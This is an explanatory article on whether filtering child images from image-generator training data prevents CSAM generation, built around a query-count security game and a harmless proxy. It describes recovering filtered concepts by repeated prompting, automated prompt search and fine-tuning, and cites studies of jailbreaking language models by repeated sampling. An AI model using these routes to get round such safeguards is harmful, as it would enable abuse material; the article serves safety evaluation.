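# Measuring how hard it is to recover removed concepts from filtered image-generating models

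## What filtering removes and what it means to recover a concept

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web, and it can then draw most of what appears often in that collection. Some people misuse these models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries. One proposed safeguard is to delete every image of a certain kind from the collection before training, such as every picture that shows a child. The reasoning is that a model trained on no images of children should be unable to draw a child.

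Researchers can test that prediction by trying to make a filtered model produce the removed concept. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without images of children and compared how many attempts each one took to produce a harmless test picture. Nobody can prove that recovering a concept is impossible, because that would mean trying every description a user might type, so they measured how difficult it was.

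### The parts of a text-to-image model

Viewed from outside, the model is a function that Creţu and colleagues write as x = M(p, z), where p is the prompt (the description the user types), z is random noise and x is the image. Software generates the noise from a number called the seed. Repeating a prompt with the same seed reproduces the image, while changing the seed produces a different one. Each attempt, or query, uses one prompt and one seed and yields one image. A prompt that fails with one seed may succeed with another, so the answer to "can this model draw a child?" is a probability.

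The model contains three networks. The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers (an embedding) that capture some of its meaning. One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, and the other half expands such a grid back into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed generating images in this compressed form because working directly on pixels took so much computing. If the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. The denoising network generates the image on this small grid.

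Training the denoising network goes like this. Take a captioned image, compress it, and mix in random noise ε, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing of the picture remains. Give the network the noisy grid z_t, the noise level t and the embedding of the caption, τ(y), and have it guess the noise that went in. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, its weights, to shrink the average of

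‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²,

which is the squared gap between the true noise and the network's guess ε_θ. The caption makes the guess easier (if it mentions a dog, whatever looks like a dog is probably not noise), and so over millions of pairs the network comes to connect words with shapes. Generation starts from pure noise. The network removes a little of it, guided by the prompt, and takes its own output as the next input. After some tens of rounds the autoencoder expands the result into a picture.

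Newer models keep this outline. *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) traces a shift in the denoising network from the U-Net, an older convolutional design, to the transformer. Some recent models predict a direction from noise to image instead of predicting the noise itself, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, point out that both kinds run the same loop to generate an image. Creţu and colleagues experimented on the older Stable Diffusion 1.x design. They expect filtering to have a similar effect on later designs because it acts on the data, but they did not test this.

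Training all three networks is expensive, so developers usually take a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder, freeze them, and train only the denoising network from scratch. Creţu and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. Filtering the training images then affects only the denoising network. The text encoder was trained separately on data that nobody filtered for this purpose, so it will generally still give the word "child" a sensible embedding, close to those of related words, but the denoising network lacks images to associate with that embedding.

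### Concepts and filtering

Creţu and colleagues define a concept by a yes-or-no property of what an image shows, such as "is a person less than 18 years old" or "wearing glasses". The definition also includes a labelling function that returns True if an image depicts something with that property and False otherwise.

The property must be defined carefully. The definition used for "child" covers photographs, paintings and digital art, including pictures that show only part of the body. With a narrower definition, a model could still learn the shape of a child from a sculpture.

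Concept filtering means removing every image-caption pair whose image contains the target concept from the training data before training begins. Only the image determines whether a pair is removed. A filter for children, for example, would keep a photograph of an empty corridor captioned "children's hospital" but remove a beach scene with a toddler in one corner, even if the caption mentions only the sea. Concept filtering differs from the routine cleaning that nearly all developers do, which removes small images and badly captioned ones but leaves the range of subjects more or less unchanged.

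The definition assumes a perfect labelling function, which real developers don't have. The common training collections hold billions of images, too many for people to check at a reasonable cost, so developers use software to label them. The software deletes some pictures that don't show a child and misses some that do. The missed pictures, called leftover images, stay in the training data. A "filtered model" is therefore a model whose developer tried to remove the concept, and any test of one measures the combined effect of filtering and the quality of the labelling software.

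### Erasing a concept, and blocking it

Two other safeguards, concept erasure and blocking, have the same goal as filtering and are often confused with it. Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it stops producing a concept. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) surveys these methods, which alter the text encoder, the denoising network or the links between them, and defines erasure by contrast with retraining on changed data. Blocking leaves the model unchanged and adds checks around it. One program refuses suspicious prompts, and another inspects each finished image and withholds unacceptable ones.

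(Usage varies. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) counts cleaning the dataset as one kind of erasure, while *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists it as a separate family of methods.)

Blocking, erasure and filtering are worth distinguishing because they fail differently. Blocking fails when users have the model on their own computers, since they can delete the checks. Erasure remains in place after a download, but the original model did learn the concept, and the edit may be incomplete. Zheng and colleagues compared edited models with the intended behaviour at each step from noise to image, and found that earlier editing methods left substantial mismatches. Perfect filtering would leave nothing to uncover, because the denoising network would not have been trained on examples of the concept.

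Filtering also takes the most computation to apply late, because the developer has to train the model again rather than edit the finished one after finding a problem. *SeFi-Image* (SeFi Team, 2026) reports using 125,000 hours of graphics-processor time on its largest model, and presents that as a small amount for the quality.

Even perfect removal has limits. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from the training data and suppressing content in the outputs, and argues that neither guarantees the other. Training a model not to output something may leave the information in the model. Generative models are also useful precisely because they go beyond their examples, so a model may produce something even if its training data contained no examples of it.

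### Why deleting the forbidden images may not suffice

The concept a developer deletes can differ from the one the developer wants to prevent. The United States definition of CSAM requires both a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and the obvious filter deletes only images that have both. That leaves many ordinary pictures of children and, unless the developer has dealt with it separately, a good deal of adult sexual content. The model may then combine concepts it learned from separate images, which is called composition.

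Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, demonstrated composition with harmless attributes. They trained image generators on faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, using pictures of people who had blond hair or wore eyeglasses, but not both. The generators still produced blond people in eyeglasses. The combination worked only above a minimum amount of training data, which suggests that partial filtering could still help if it pushed a concept below that minimum.

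To prevent composition, a filter therefore has to remove at least one of the component concepts. Removing all images of either concept also removes the images that combine them. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter "child" because a filter needs a clear boundary, and an age limit is clearer than "sexually explicit conduct". Kale and colleagues describe the opposite approach, in which developers remove adult material and keep images of children.

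A more drastic filter deletes every image of a person. Alex Nichol and colleagues tried this in 2022 and afterwards could not prompt their model for people of any kind. So a wide enough filter may well stop people from misusing a model through prompts alone. It also makes the model far less general than any on the market, so the practical question is whether a narrower filter would be enough.

Bogen and colleagues find the same difficulty with copyright. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man they can find, snapshots of people in Halloween costumes may well remain. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would instead remove a great deal that the developer meant to keep. Their real example is CommonCanvas, an image model that can generate Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of the character came from personal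 photographs. Composition isn't needed to explain that case, since the training data included the character in pictures that the developers had not chosen to exclude.

The *unwanted concept* is what the developer wants the model to be unable to depict, and the filtered concept may be only one part of it. Recovering the unwanted concept means getting an image that shows the whole combination. If a model trained without images of children produces a picture of a child, that proves the filter missed some images, but not that the model can combine a child with the rest of the unwanted concept. A fair test therefore has to prompt for the whole combination at once.

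### Two routes to recovery

Someone who wants to recover the concept can query the model as it is, or alter it first and query the altered version. Creţu and colleagues describe both approaches with one scheme. The user applies an alteration T to the model M, which gives M′ = T(M), and then generates images from M′ with a prompt and noise of their choice. When the user queries the original model, T leaves M unchanged.

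People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of images. Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the user adds to the original model. Adapters are often called LoRAs, after the method that produces them. Fine-tuning can supply the examples that the filter removed.

How a person can try to recover a concept depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. A closed-weight model stays on the provider's machines, and users can usually only send prompts and receive images, without controlling the weights or the noise. The provider can also add blocking on top of the filter and watch for repeated attempts. Users of an open-weight model download the parameters, so they can choose the noise, remove any checks and fine-tune the model. Some providers, however, sell fine-tuning of closed models as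 a service.

To protect a closed-weight model, a filter would have to make the number of queries before a success very large. That is not enough for an open-weight model, for which Creţu and colleagues require that a successful alteration take about as much work as training a new model. Zheng and colleagues don't hold defences to that standard. They exclude fine-tuning from the attacks they defend against because, they argue, anyone who can retrain a model can in principle bring back erased or filtered concepts.

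### How child safety raised the question

Child-protection groups have asked developers to filter training data. In July 2023 Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and the organisation All Tech Is Human convened a working group with AI companies. This led to Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of principles and recommended measures. In it, Thorn recommends that developers of open-source models make "best efforts" to keep images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. The stated reason is that a model trained on both can combine them. Thorn rated the measure's expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades, and expected it to hinder both direct misuse and misuse after fine-tuning, which are both possible for users of open-source models.

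In *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, Polgar (2024) announced on 23 April 2024 that ten companies had joined the effort, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke became the eleventh that July (Invoke, 2024). The companies committed to the principles, which are looser than the measure because developers are asked to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in the training data but can choose how. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) reports Creţu's observation that many companies publicly support such recommendations without disclosing which measures they have deployed or how well they work.

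Creţu and colleagues note that others have called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities, citing Bogen and colleagues. The cited passage is more reserved and concerns machine unlearning, the attempt to undo the effect of particular training data on a model. Researchers in that field commonly call retraining from scratch without those data the gold standard. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks on purpose, because retraining removes the influence of the deleted examples but does not guarantee anything about what the new model can generate. On CSAM, they write that removal may be necessary but is not sufficient.

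Creţu and colleagues report that when they began their study, nobody had checked whether filtering out children would achieve what its supporters hoped. Because generating CSAM is a crime even for researchers, they tested a benign proxy, a harmless concept that stands in for one that is illegal or unethical to generate. Their proxy was a child wearing glasses. The child is the filtered part, as in the real case, and the glasses replace the sexual content.

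## The number of queries as a measure of difficulty

If a filtered model produces one picture of a child wearing glasses, the filter hasn't made such pictures impossible, but it may have made them rare. A safeguard that requires three million attempts to get around is much more useful than one that requires three. Creţu and colleagues therefore treat misuse as a game of chance that a user plays against the model, and they measure difficulty by the number of queries the user needs to win.

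### The security game

The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers define a system's security by the odds that an attacker wins a precisely described game. The user starts by choosing a strategy, which consists of an alteration T, a distribution of prompts P and a distribution of noise Z. (A distribution can be as plain as "any description on this list, each equally likely".) The user also fixes a target, meaning the labels that the image has to earn. Then the game runs in four steps:

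1. Apply T to the model, or leave the model alone.
2. Draw a prompt from P and noise from Z.
3. Generate one image.
4. Have a judge label the image. The user wins if the labels match the target.

The model needs altering at most once, so a user who keeps trying repeats only steps 2 to 4 with each query. The success rate r is the probability of winning with a single query.

The user chooses how specific the target is. It might be just "a child wearing glasses", or it might also require a photorealistic style, a certain apparent age or the likeness of a particular person. Each added requirement lowers r, and so does a stricter judge.

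The value of r therefore depends on the strategy, the target and the judge as well as the model. In text generation, for example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models produce a rare, expensive kind of output, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

### From the success rate to Q

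If one query succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r. If the queries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

Q is the smallest n for which this chance reaches 95 percent, or equivalently for which (1 − r)^n is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − r) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round, and so

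Q = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), rounded up.

At r = 0.23 the division gives 11.5, so Q is 12. Eleven queries would leave a 5.6 percent chance of total failure, slightly above the 5 percent limit, and twelve leave 4.3 percent. At r = 0.30 the division gives 8.4, so Q is 9, and at r = 0.35 it gives 6.95, so Q is 7. Creţu and colleagues report these values of Q for prompting their filtered models. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so Q is about 3/r. A one-in-a-thousand success rate therefore means roughly 3,000 queries.

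The 95 percent threshold is a choice, and it makes Q a rather pessimistic figure for the user. Someone with r = 0.23 has a better than even chance of success within three queries and needs 4.3 on average, but should allow for twelve to be fairly sure of success. With a 99 percent threshold, the same model would have a Q of 18.

A stricter target can change Q just as much. If 23 percent of images show a child wearing glasses but only half of those look like photographs, a user who needs a photograph has r = 0.115 and a Q of 25, even though the model and prompts are the same.

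To estimate r, Creţu and colleagues generated a batch of images, had people judge them, and took the share of judgments that counted as a success. They used 900 images to test plain prompting of each filtered model and 100 in most other experiments, with one image per prompt in the experiments that drew on their prompt list. A hundred images pin r down only loosely. If 35 of them succeed, the usual 95 percent interval for r runs from about 0.26 to 0.44, which puts Q anywhere from 6 to 10. With 900 images and a rate of 0.23, Q lies between 11 and 14. (Both calculations treat each image as a clean yes or no, which is a simplification, since several people rated each one and they sometimes disagreed.)

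Putting an estimated r into the formula also introduces a small bias. Programmers who test code-writing models call the formula's result pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempted programs works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that inserting the measured rate into 1 − (1 − r)^k consistently underestimates the chance of success. The curve flattens as r rises, so underestimating r lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it.

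The alternative is to count. Take n attempts of which c succeeded, imagine drawing k of them without replacement, and work out how often all k would be failures:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 23 successes in 100 images and k = 12, this gives 96.5 percent where the simple formula gives 95.7. Q would come out as 11 instead of 12. With 207 successes in 900 images, Q is 12 either way. So the simple formula makes a model look very slightly safer than it is, but the error is trivial beside the uncertainty in r.

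### From queries to time

Twelve queries sounds like very few, but whether a number of queries is large depends on how long each one takes. Creţu and colleagues call a model secure against a given strategy if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max,

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model (zero if the user leaves it alone), t₂ is the time needed to generate and judge one image, and t_max is a period that the developer considers long enough. They suggest 20 years as an example.

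For recovery to take twenty years (about 631 million seconds) at 10 seconds a query, Q would have to be about 63 million and r about 5 in 100 million. With a Q of 12, recovery takes two minutes. Going from two minutes to twenty years would require the success rate to fall by a factor of nearly five million, so a filter that halves r, or even cuts it to a hundredth, falls far short of the goal. The required Q is lower on a slower machine, since generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a graphics processor, but a developer can hardly count on users having slow machines.

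The formula also accounts for the separate standard that Creţu and colleagues set for open-weight models. Existing ways of altering a model take less than an hour, and an hour is only enough time for 360 queries at 10 seconds each. Suppose a filter raises Q for direct prompting to 10,000, which is more than a day of work, but an hour spent altering the model brings Q back down to 10. A user who alters the model finishes in about an hour and two minutes, and would finish just as quickly if the filter raised Q for direct prompting to ten million. Only a t₁ close to t_max would give the 20 years.

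### What a run of failures proves

Now suppose that a tester makes n queries and every one fails. It would be wrong to conclude that r is zero. What the tester can do is rule out values of r that would have made such a run very unlikely. The 95 percent upper limit on r is the value at which n failures in a row would have had just a 5 percent chance:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05.

This is the equation that defines Q, with n in place of Q. The highest success rate compatible with the test therefore corresponds to Q = n, and the tester can certify only that Q is at least n. After 100 queries without a success, the upper limit on r is about 3 percent and the certified minimum for Q is 100, or about 17 minutes at 10 seconds a query. If one of the n queries succeeds, the certified minimum falls to roughly 0.63n.

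A test can therefore certify no more difficulty than the number of queries the tester ran. Supporting a claim of 20 years' protection by this method would require 63 million queries without a success, which would take 20 years of machine time. A report that researchers could not get the model to produce the concept means little unless it also gives the number of attempts.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a similar limit for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. An unbiased estimate exists only if the tester has drawn at least k samples, so a hundred images can yield one for 100 queries but not for 1,000. To estimate the chance of success over more queries than that, the tester has to accept some bias or add an assumption about how success rates behave.

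This problem can be partly avoided for language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling, in which researchers make a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from it, and then reweight the results by how likely the original model was to produce each one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If they tested the original model directly, they would need about 30,000 samples to be fairly sure of seeing even one case. However, the reweighting requires knowing how probable each output is under both models, and image generators of the kind described here supply only the image, without the word-by-word probabilities that a language model provides. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is also still about 2,000 times the success rate allowed in the 20-year example.

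### What an average over prompts hides

So far r has been a single number, but some prompts work much better than others. If half the prompts on a hypothetical list succeed 46 percent of the time and the other half never succeed, the average success rate is 23 percent.

A user who draws a fresh prompt for every query has a 23 percent chance of success each time, so the formula applies and Q is 12. A user who picks one prompt at random and keeps using it has a 50 percent chance of picking a useless one. That user's overall chance of success approaches 50 percent but never reaches 95 percent, so no finite Q exists. A user who has already found a good prompt has r = 0.46 and needs only 5 queries.

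The same list of prompts and the same model thus give a Q of 12, infinity or 5, depending on what the user does and knows. Creţu and colleagues modelled a user who draws fresh prompts from a list, and for that user the average is the right measure. But with one image per prompt, a tester can't distinguish the half-and-half list from a list on which every prompt succeeds 23 percent of the time, because 900 images would contain about 207 successes in either case. The tester would have to run each prompt with many seeds to tell the lists apart.

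This also matters for anyone who wants more than one image. Q counts only the queries up to the first success. On the uniform list, the second image takes as many queries as the first, but on the uneven list it takes far fewer, because the first success shows the user which prompt to reuse.

The same effect puzzled researchers studying language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked at data on repeated attempts at solving mathematics problems and at getting models to answer harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance of every attempt failing shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, in line with (1 − r)^n. Averaged over the whole set, this chance often shrank far more slowly, as a power of n, because a few items with tiny success rates kept failing long after the others had succeeded. After enough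 attempts, those few items account for almost all of the average failure rate.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of success within k attempts on one randomly chosen item as 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all items, where p is an item's success rate. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, that average is 1/(k + 1), so reaching a 95 percent chance takes 19 attempts. With a new random item for each attempt, the success rate is 0.5 per attempt and 5 attempts are enough. Sticking with one random item is never quicker than switching, and it is slower whenever the items' success rates differ.

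Uneven success rates can even reverse a comparison. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two ways of attacking a language model, making repeated attempts at each harmful request in a set. The method that did worse with one attempt per request did better with fifteen. This can't happen with fresh prompts and one average r, since a higher r then always means a Q that is lower or the same. It can happen as soon as researchers count repeated attempts at the same items. (Such reversals may not be common. *Leak@k* (2025), which applies the same at-least-one-success measure to language models after machine unlearning, reports that the amount leaked rises sharply with the number of samples but that the ranking of unlearning methods mostly stays put.)

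A tester who knows how success rates vary between requests can estimate the results of more attempts than anyone has made. Feng and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a standard curve that can be bell-shaped or U-shaped, to the success rates of individual requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler extrapolation.

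Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied the most dangerous prompts directly. Each prompt has its own "elicitation probability", which is r for that prompt alone. In a large enough set of prompts, the highest of these probabilities account for much of the risk, and a small test will usually miss them. The researchers therefore took the ten highest values in a small test and put them on a transformed scale. In theory, the extreme values on this scale fall along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers extended the line to larger numbers of prompts.

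One method uses 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In tests involving harmful chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low, the dangerous error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. The chance of at least one harmful answer could also be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one.

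An error of a factor of ten is large, but it might be acceptable for this purpose. A Q of 12 and a Q of 63 million differ by more than six orders of magnitude, so a forecast with that error could still show which end a model is nearer.

Applying the method to filtered image models would take a lot of work, however. Most of the forecasts relied on reading probabilities directly from the language model. Where Jones and colleagues had to sample repeatedly instead, they used at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million outputs in total. Creţu and colleagues had people judge about 2,400 images of the proxy in all. Some of the effort could be focused on the prompts where more sampling is most useful. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose, after a shallow first pass, which of the prompts that have not yet failed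 to sample further.

The forecasts also apply only to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of prompt. They note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, and someone trying to get round a filter is such an adversary.

### Stating the gap from the unfiltered baseline

A high Q may mean that the filter worked, or only that the model is poor at drawing children, glasses, or most things. The filter's effect is therefore the difference between the filtered model and an unfiltered baseline, which is the same model trained on the full data. At least three measures can express that difference, and they can give very different impressions. The success rates in this table are invented.

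| r, unfiltered | r, filtered | Q, unfiltered | Q, filtered | Extra queries | Ratio of Q | Difference in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.23 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 0.006 | 0.0023 | 498 | 1,301 | 803 | 2.6 | 0.0037 |
| 0.60 | 0.0023 | 4 | 1,301 | 1,297 | 325 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.00000005 | 4 | 60 million | 60 million | 15 million | 0.60 |

Extra queries are the additional work that the filter creates for the user. Multiplying them by the time per query gives the delay, which is 80 seconds in the top row at 10 seconds per query. Creţu and colleagues mostly describe their results this way, as in "only a few more queries". However, the measure depends heavily on the baseline. In the first two rows, the filter cuts the success rate by the same factor, but the extra queries rise from 8 to 803 because the second model already had a low success rate without the filter.

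The ratio of Q is steadier. For small success rates it is almost the same as the ratio of the two values of r, so it measures how many times harder the filter made the task. It would be the natural figure for extrapolating from an easy proxy to a harder concept if a filter cut both success rates by the same factor, but that is a big assumption. The ratio is crude when Q is small, since rounding matters a lot between 3 and 4. It can also sound more impressive than it is, since "three times as hard" describes the same top row as "eight more tries".

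The difference in r is the easiest figure to analyse statistically but the worst guide to security. It can never exceed the baseline's success rate. In the last two rows it is 0.60 to two decimal places, yet one filter delays a user by less than four hours and the other by about 19 years. Once the filtered model's success rate is close to zero, lowering it further barely changes the difference but can greatly increase the delay.

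These figures don't measure the filter's effect if the unfiltered model can't draw the target either, because filtering can't remove an ability the model wouldn't have had anyway. Creţu and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to testing more complicated proxies, which might need models trained on much more data than theirs.

### Why a small Q is stronger evidence than a large one

Creţu and colleagues argue that a small Q is enough to show that a defence fails, but a large Q is not enough to show that it works. A large Q shows only that the particular attack tried needed many queries, and a different attack might need fewer.

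A measured Q describes one strategy, and a user may choose a better one. Sampling error aside, Q can overstate the difficulty for someone who knows the best strategy, but it can't understate it. When Creţu and colleagues tried a second way of choosing prompts on their own models, Q fell from 12 to 9 on one model and from 9 to 7 on the other. Other strategies might lower it further. Nobody knows how to measure what share of all possible strategies a test has covered, and Creţu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

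The time criterion has a similar weakness, because the developer has to guess how long people will wait and what machines they have. People who make CSAM already break the law and may well cooperate. They could rent computers and share the cost. A thousand machines running in parallel would get through 63 million queries in about a week, and r would have to be another thousand times lower for the task to still take them 20 years. Creţu and colleagues also suggest that someone who considers the alternatives riskier might accept waiting for days.

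The game tests filtering alone, but the provider of a closed-weight model can also watch for repeated attempts. If the provider catches one attempt in five, a user who needs 4 queries goes unnoticed 41 percent of the time, while a user who needs 12 does so only 7 percent of the time. The eight extra queries add little delay, but they might help by giving the provider more chances to catch the user. Creţu and colleagues agree that researchers should study filtering in combination with other defences, but they doubt that small barriers will deter determined users, who can spread their queries over several accounts.

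## Models trained with and without images of children

The security game compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. To build the filter, Creţu and colleagues first looked for the best existing software for detecting children in images. They then trained pairs of models, one with the flagged images and one without, and counted the queries each model required.

### Finding the children

To test a detector, researchers need images that people have already labelled. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) provides labels for 10,000 images from CC3M, a public collection of about 3.3 million web images with tidied captions. Creţu was also one of the two lead researchers on that project. Two people labelled every image by apparent age, choosing "child" whenever they thought it more likely than not that someone in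 the picture was under 18. They labelled 1,675 images as showing a child and 8,262 as not showing one. They still disagreed about the other 63 after discussion, and left those out of the tests.

In Kireev and colleagues' first tests, the best detector found 75.3 percent of the child images. It combined a commercial age estimator, which works from faces, with a language model that judged only the caption. The age estimator failed when a child's face was hidden or turned away. The language model failed when the caption left out the child, because people describe what interests them. One caption mentioned a whale washed up on a beach but not the child in the picture.

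Creţu and colleagues tested more than twenty detectors. Some estimated age from faces, or from faces and bodies. Others were visual question answering models, which answer questions about an image. For captions, they tried word lists and a language model. They also paired image detectors with caption detectors, flagging an image if either one did. Besides the CC3M images, they used 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a much larger web collection in which every image contains a human face. They labelled the 2,000 images themselves and found that 237 showed a child.

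The table gives the detector of each kind that found the most children.

| Test images | Detector works from | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

A question answering model that used both the picture and the caption found 89.8 percent of the children in CC3M and wrongly flagged 13.0 percent of the other images. Adding a long word list raised the share of children found to 93.9 percent, but it also raised the share of other images wrongly flagged by about 22 points. In the test set, that means roughly 70 more child images found and 1,800 more false alarms, or about 26 false alarms for each extra child image. Many of the false alarms were obvious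 mistakes. The software searched for strings of letters, so a caption containing "celebration" counted as a mention of a child because the word contains "brat".

Swapping in a different language model inside the question answering model gave 94.0 percent, which is no real improvement. (The original version had trained on some of the CC3M test images. Leaving those out moved the detection rates by no more than two or three points and didn't change the ranking.)

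### What the filter cost and what it left behind

For CC3M, Creţu and colleagues used the detector with the 93.9 percent detection rate. The best detector for LAION-Face relied on two paid services and would have cost an estimated $23,400. It also took 7.5 seconds per image, so labelling all 34.3 million images one after another would have taken about eight years. (The paper's figure is 11,920 days, four times what that speed implies.) The team therefore used the CC3M detector on LAION-Face as well, where it found 87.3 percent of the children.

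Even this less computationally demanding detector took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors to filter LAION-Face. Training a model on the same collection took five days on four processors, so filtering used more than three times as much processor time.

A commercial collection is far larger. At 0.17 seconds per image, a single processor would take more than ten years to label two billion images, but the work splits easily, and a thousand processors would finish in about four days. A large company could afford that. Accuracy would be a harder problem, because missing 6 percent of the children in a collection that size would leave millions of pictures of children in it.

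Creţu and colleagues were able to download 2.27 million of the images in CC3M. Software found people in about 951,000 of them, and 16.9 percent of the hand-labelled images with people showed a child, which suggests roughly 161,000 images of children. The filter missed 6.1 percent of these, leaving about 9,800 in the dataset. This is a minimum estimate because it assumes that no children appeared in the images where the software found no people.

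For LAION-Face, the same calculation gives about 4.1 million child images, of which the filter missed 12.7 percent, or about 519,000. This last figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from only 30 missed pictures in the hand-labelled sample. Sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 330,000 to 700,000.

The filter deleted a little over a quarter of each collection. The estimated share of images that showed a child fell from 7.1 to 0.6 percent in CC3M and from 11.9 to 2.1 percent in LAION-Face. About three-quarters of the images deleted from CC3M and three-fifths of those deleted from LAION-Face showed no child.

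### Training the matched models

For each collection, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the data and another on the data left after filtering. They trained the denoising networks from scratch, because a network already trained on images of children would have kept some of what it learned.

Two models trained on identical data can differ in how well they draw a child in glasses, because the initial weights, the order of the images and the noise used in training are all random. A filtered model could therefore do worse by chance. The researchers gave both models in a pair the same initial weights, data order, noise and training settings, so any remaining difference should come from the deleted images.

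The pictures suggest that the matching worked. Given the same prompt and seed, the two models in a pair often produced nearly the same picture, with similar clothing, background and position of the head and hands, except that the person looked older in the filtered model's version.

However, the comparison confounds the absence of children with the smaller size of the training set. Filtering also removed hundreds of thousands of images without children from CC3M and millions from LAION-Face. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train another model on data with the same number of images removed at random.

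The models were also small by commercial standards and produced images of 256 by 256 pixels. Creţu and colleagues accepted that the quality would fall short of the best available, but argued that it was good enough for a relative comparison as long as the unfiltered models could generate a recognisable child.

### How many more queries

The target was a child wearing glasses. With a list of hand-built prompts, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model.

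Koltermann gives the gap between unfiltered and filtered models as "up to about 10 additional prompts". Since the highest filtered value is 12, Q for the unfiltered CC3M model must be about 2, meaning a success rate of at least 78 percent. If the gap were 9, the unfiltered Q would be 3 and the success rate at least 63 percent. Raters were about equally confident in the output of the two unfiltered models, so Q for the unfiltered LAION-Face model is probably also 2 or 3, and the gap for LAION-Face is probably 6 or 7.

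If each query takes 10 seconds, ten more queries add 100 seconds. Further training on pictures of children nearly eliminates that delay.

On a seven-point scale, raters were 2.4 points less confident that images showed a child in glasses when they came from the filtered CC3M model rather than the unfiltered one. For LAION-Face, the difference was 2.1 points. Both differences are far too large to be chance. But the success rate fell proportionally much less than the number of child images. In CC3M, the filter removed about 94 percent of child images, while the success rate dropped from around 70 or 80 percent to 23 percent, roughly a factor of three.

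Creţu and colleagues also used software to search for effective prompts automatically. This search produced lower Q values, 9 for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face, but there are two reasons to be careful with them.

One limitation is the sample size of only 100 images per model. At that size, a success rate of 30 percent is compatible with any Q from 7 to 13, so the data don't establish that the search beat the hand-built list.

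The other reason is that these values of Q count only the images the searches returned, which were the only ones the human raters assessed. Each search generated about 200 images and returned one that its own software had already judged a success. Getting nine such images would take nine searches, or about 1,800 generated images, which is five hours of work at 10 seconds per image. Someone who found a good prompt could reuse it and skip most of that work. Still, the search mainly saves human effort, and its Q is not directly comparable with the Q of 12 for typing prompts from a list.

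### What else the filter changed

Pictures of children often also show parents, toys, swings and school buses. Removing these pictures from the training data leaves fewer examples of all of these, so a filter aimed at one concept may make the model worse at generating others.

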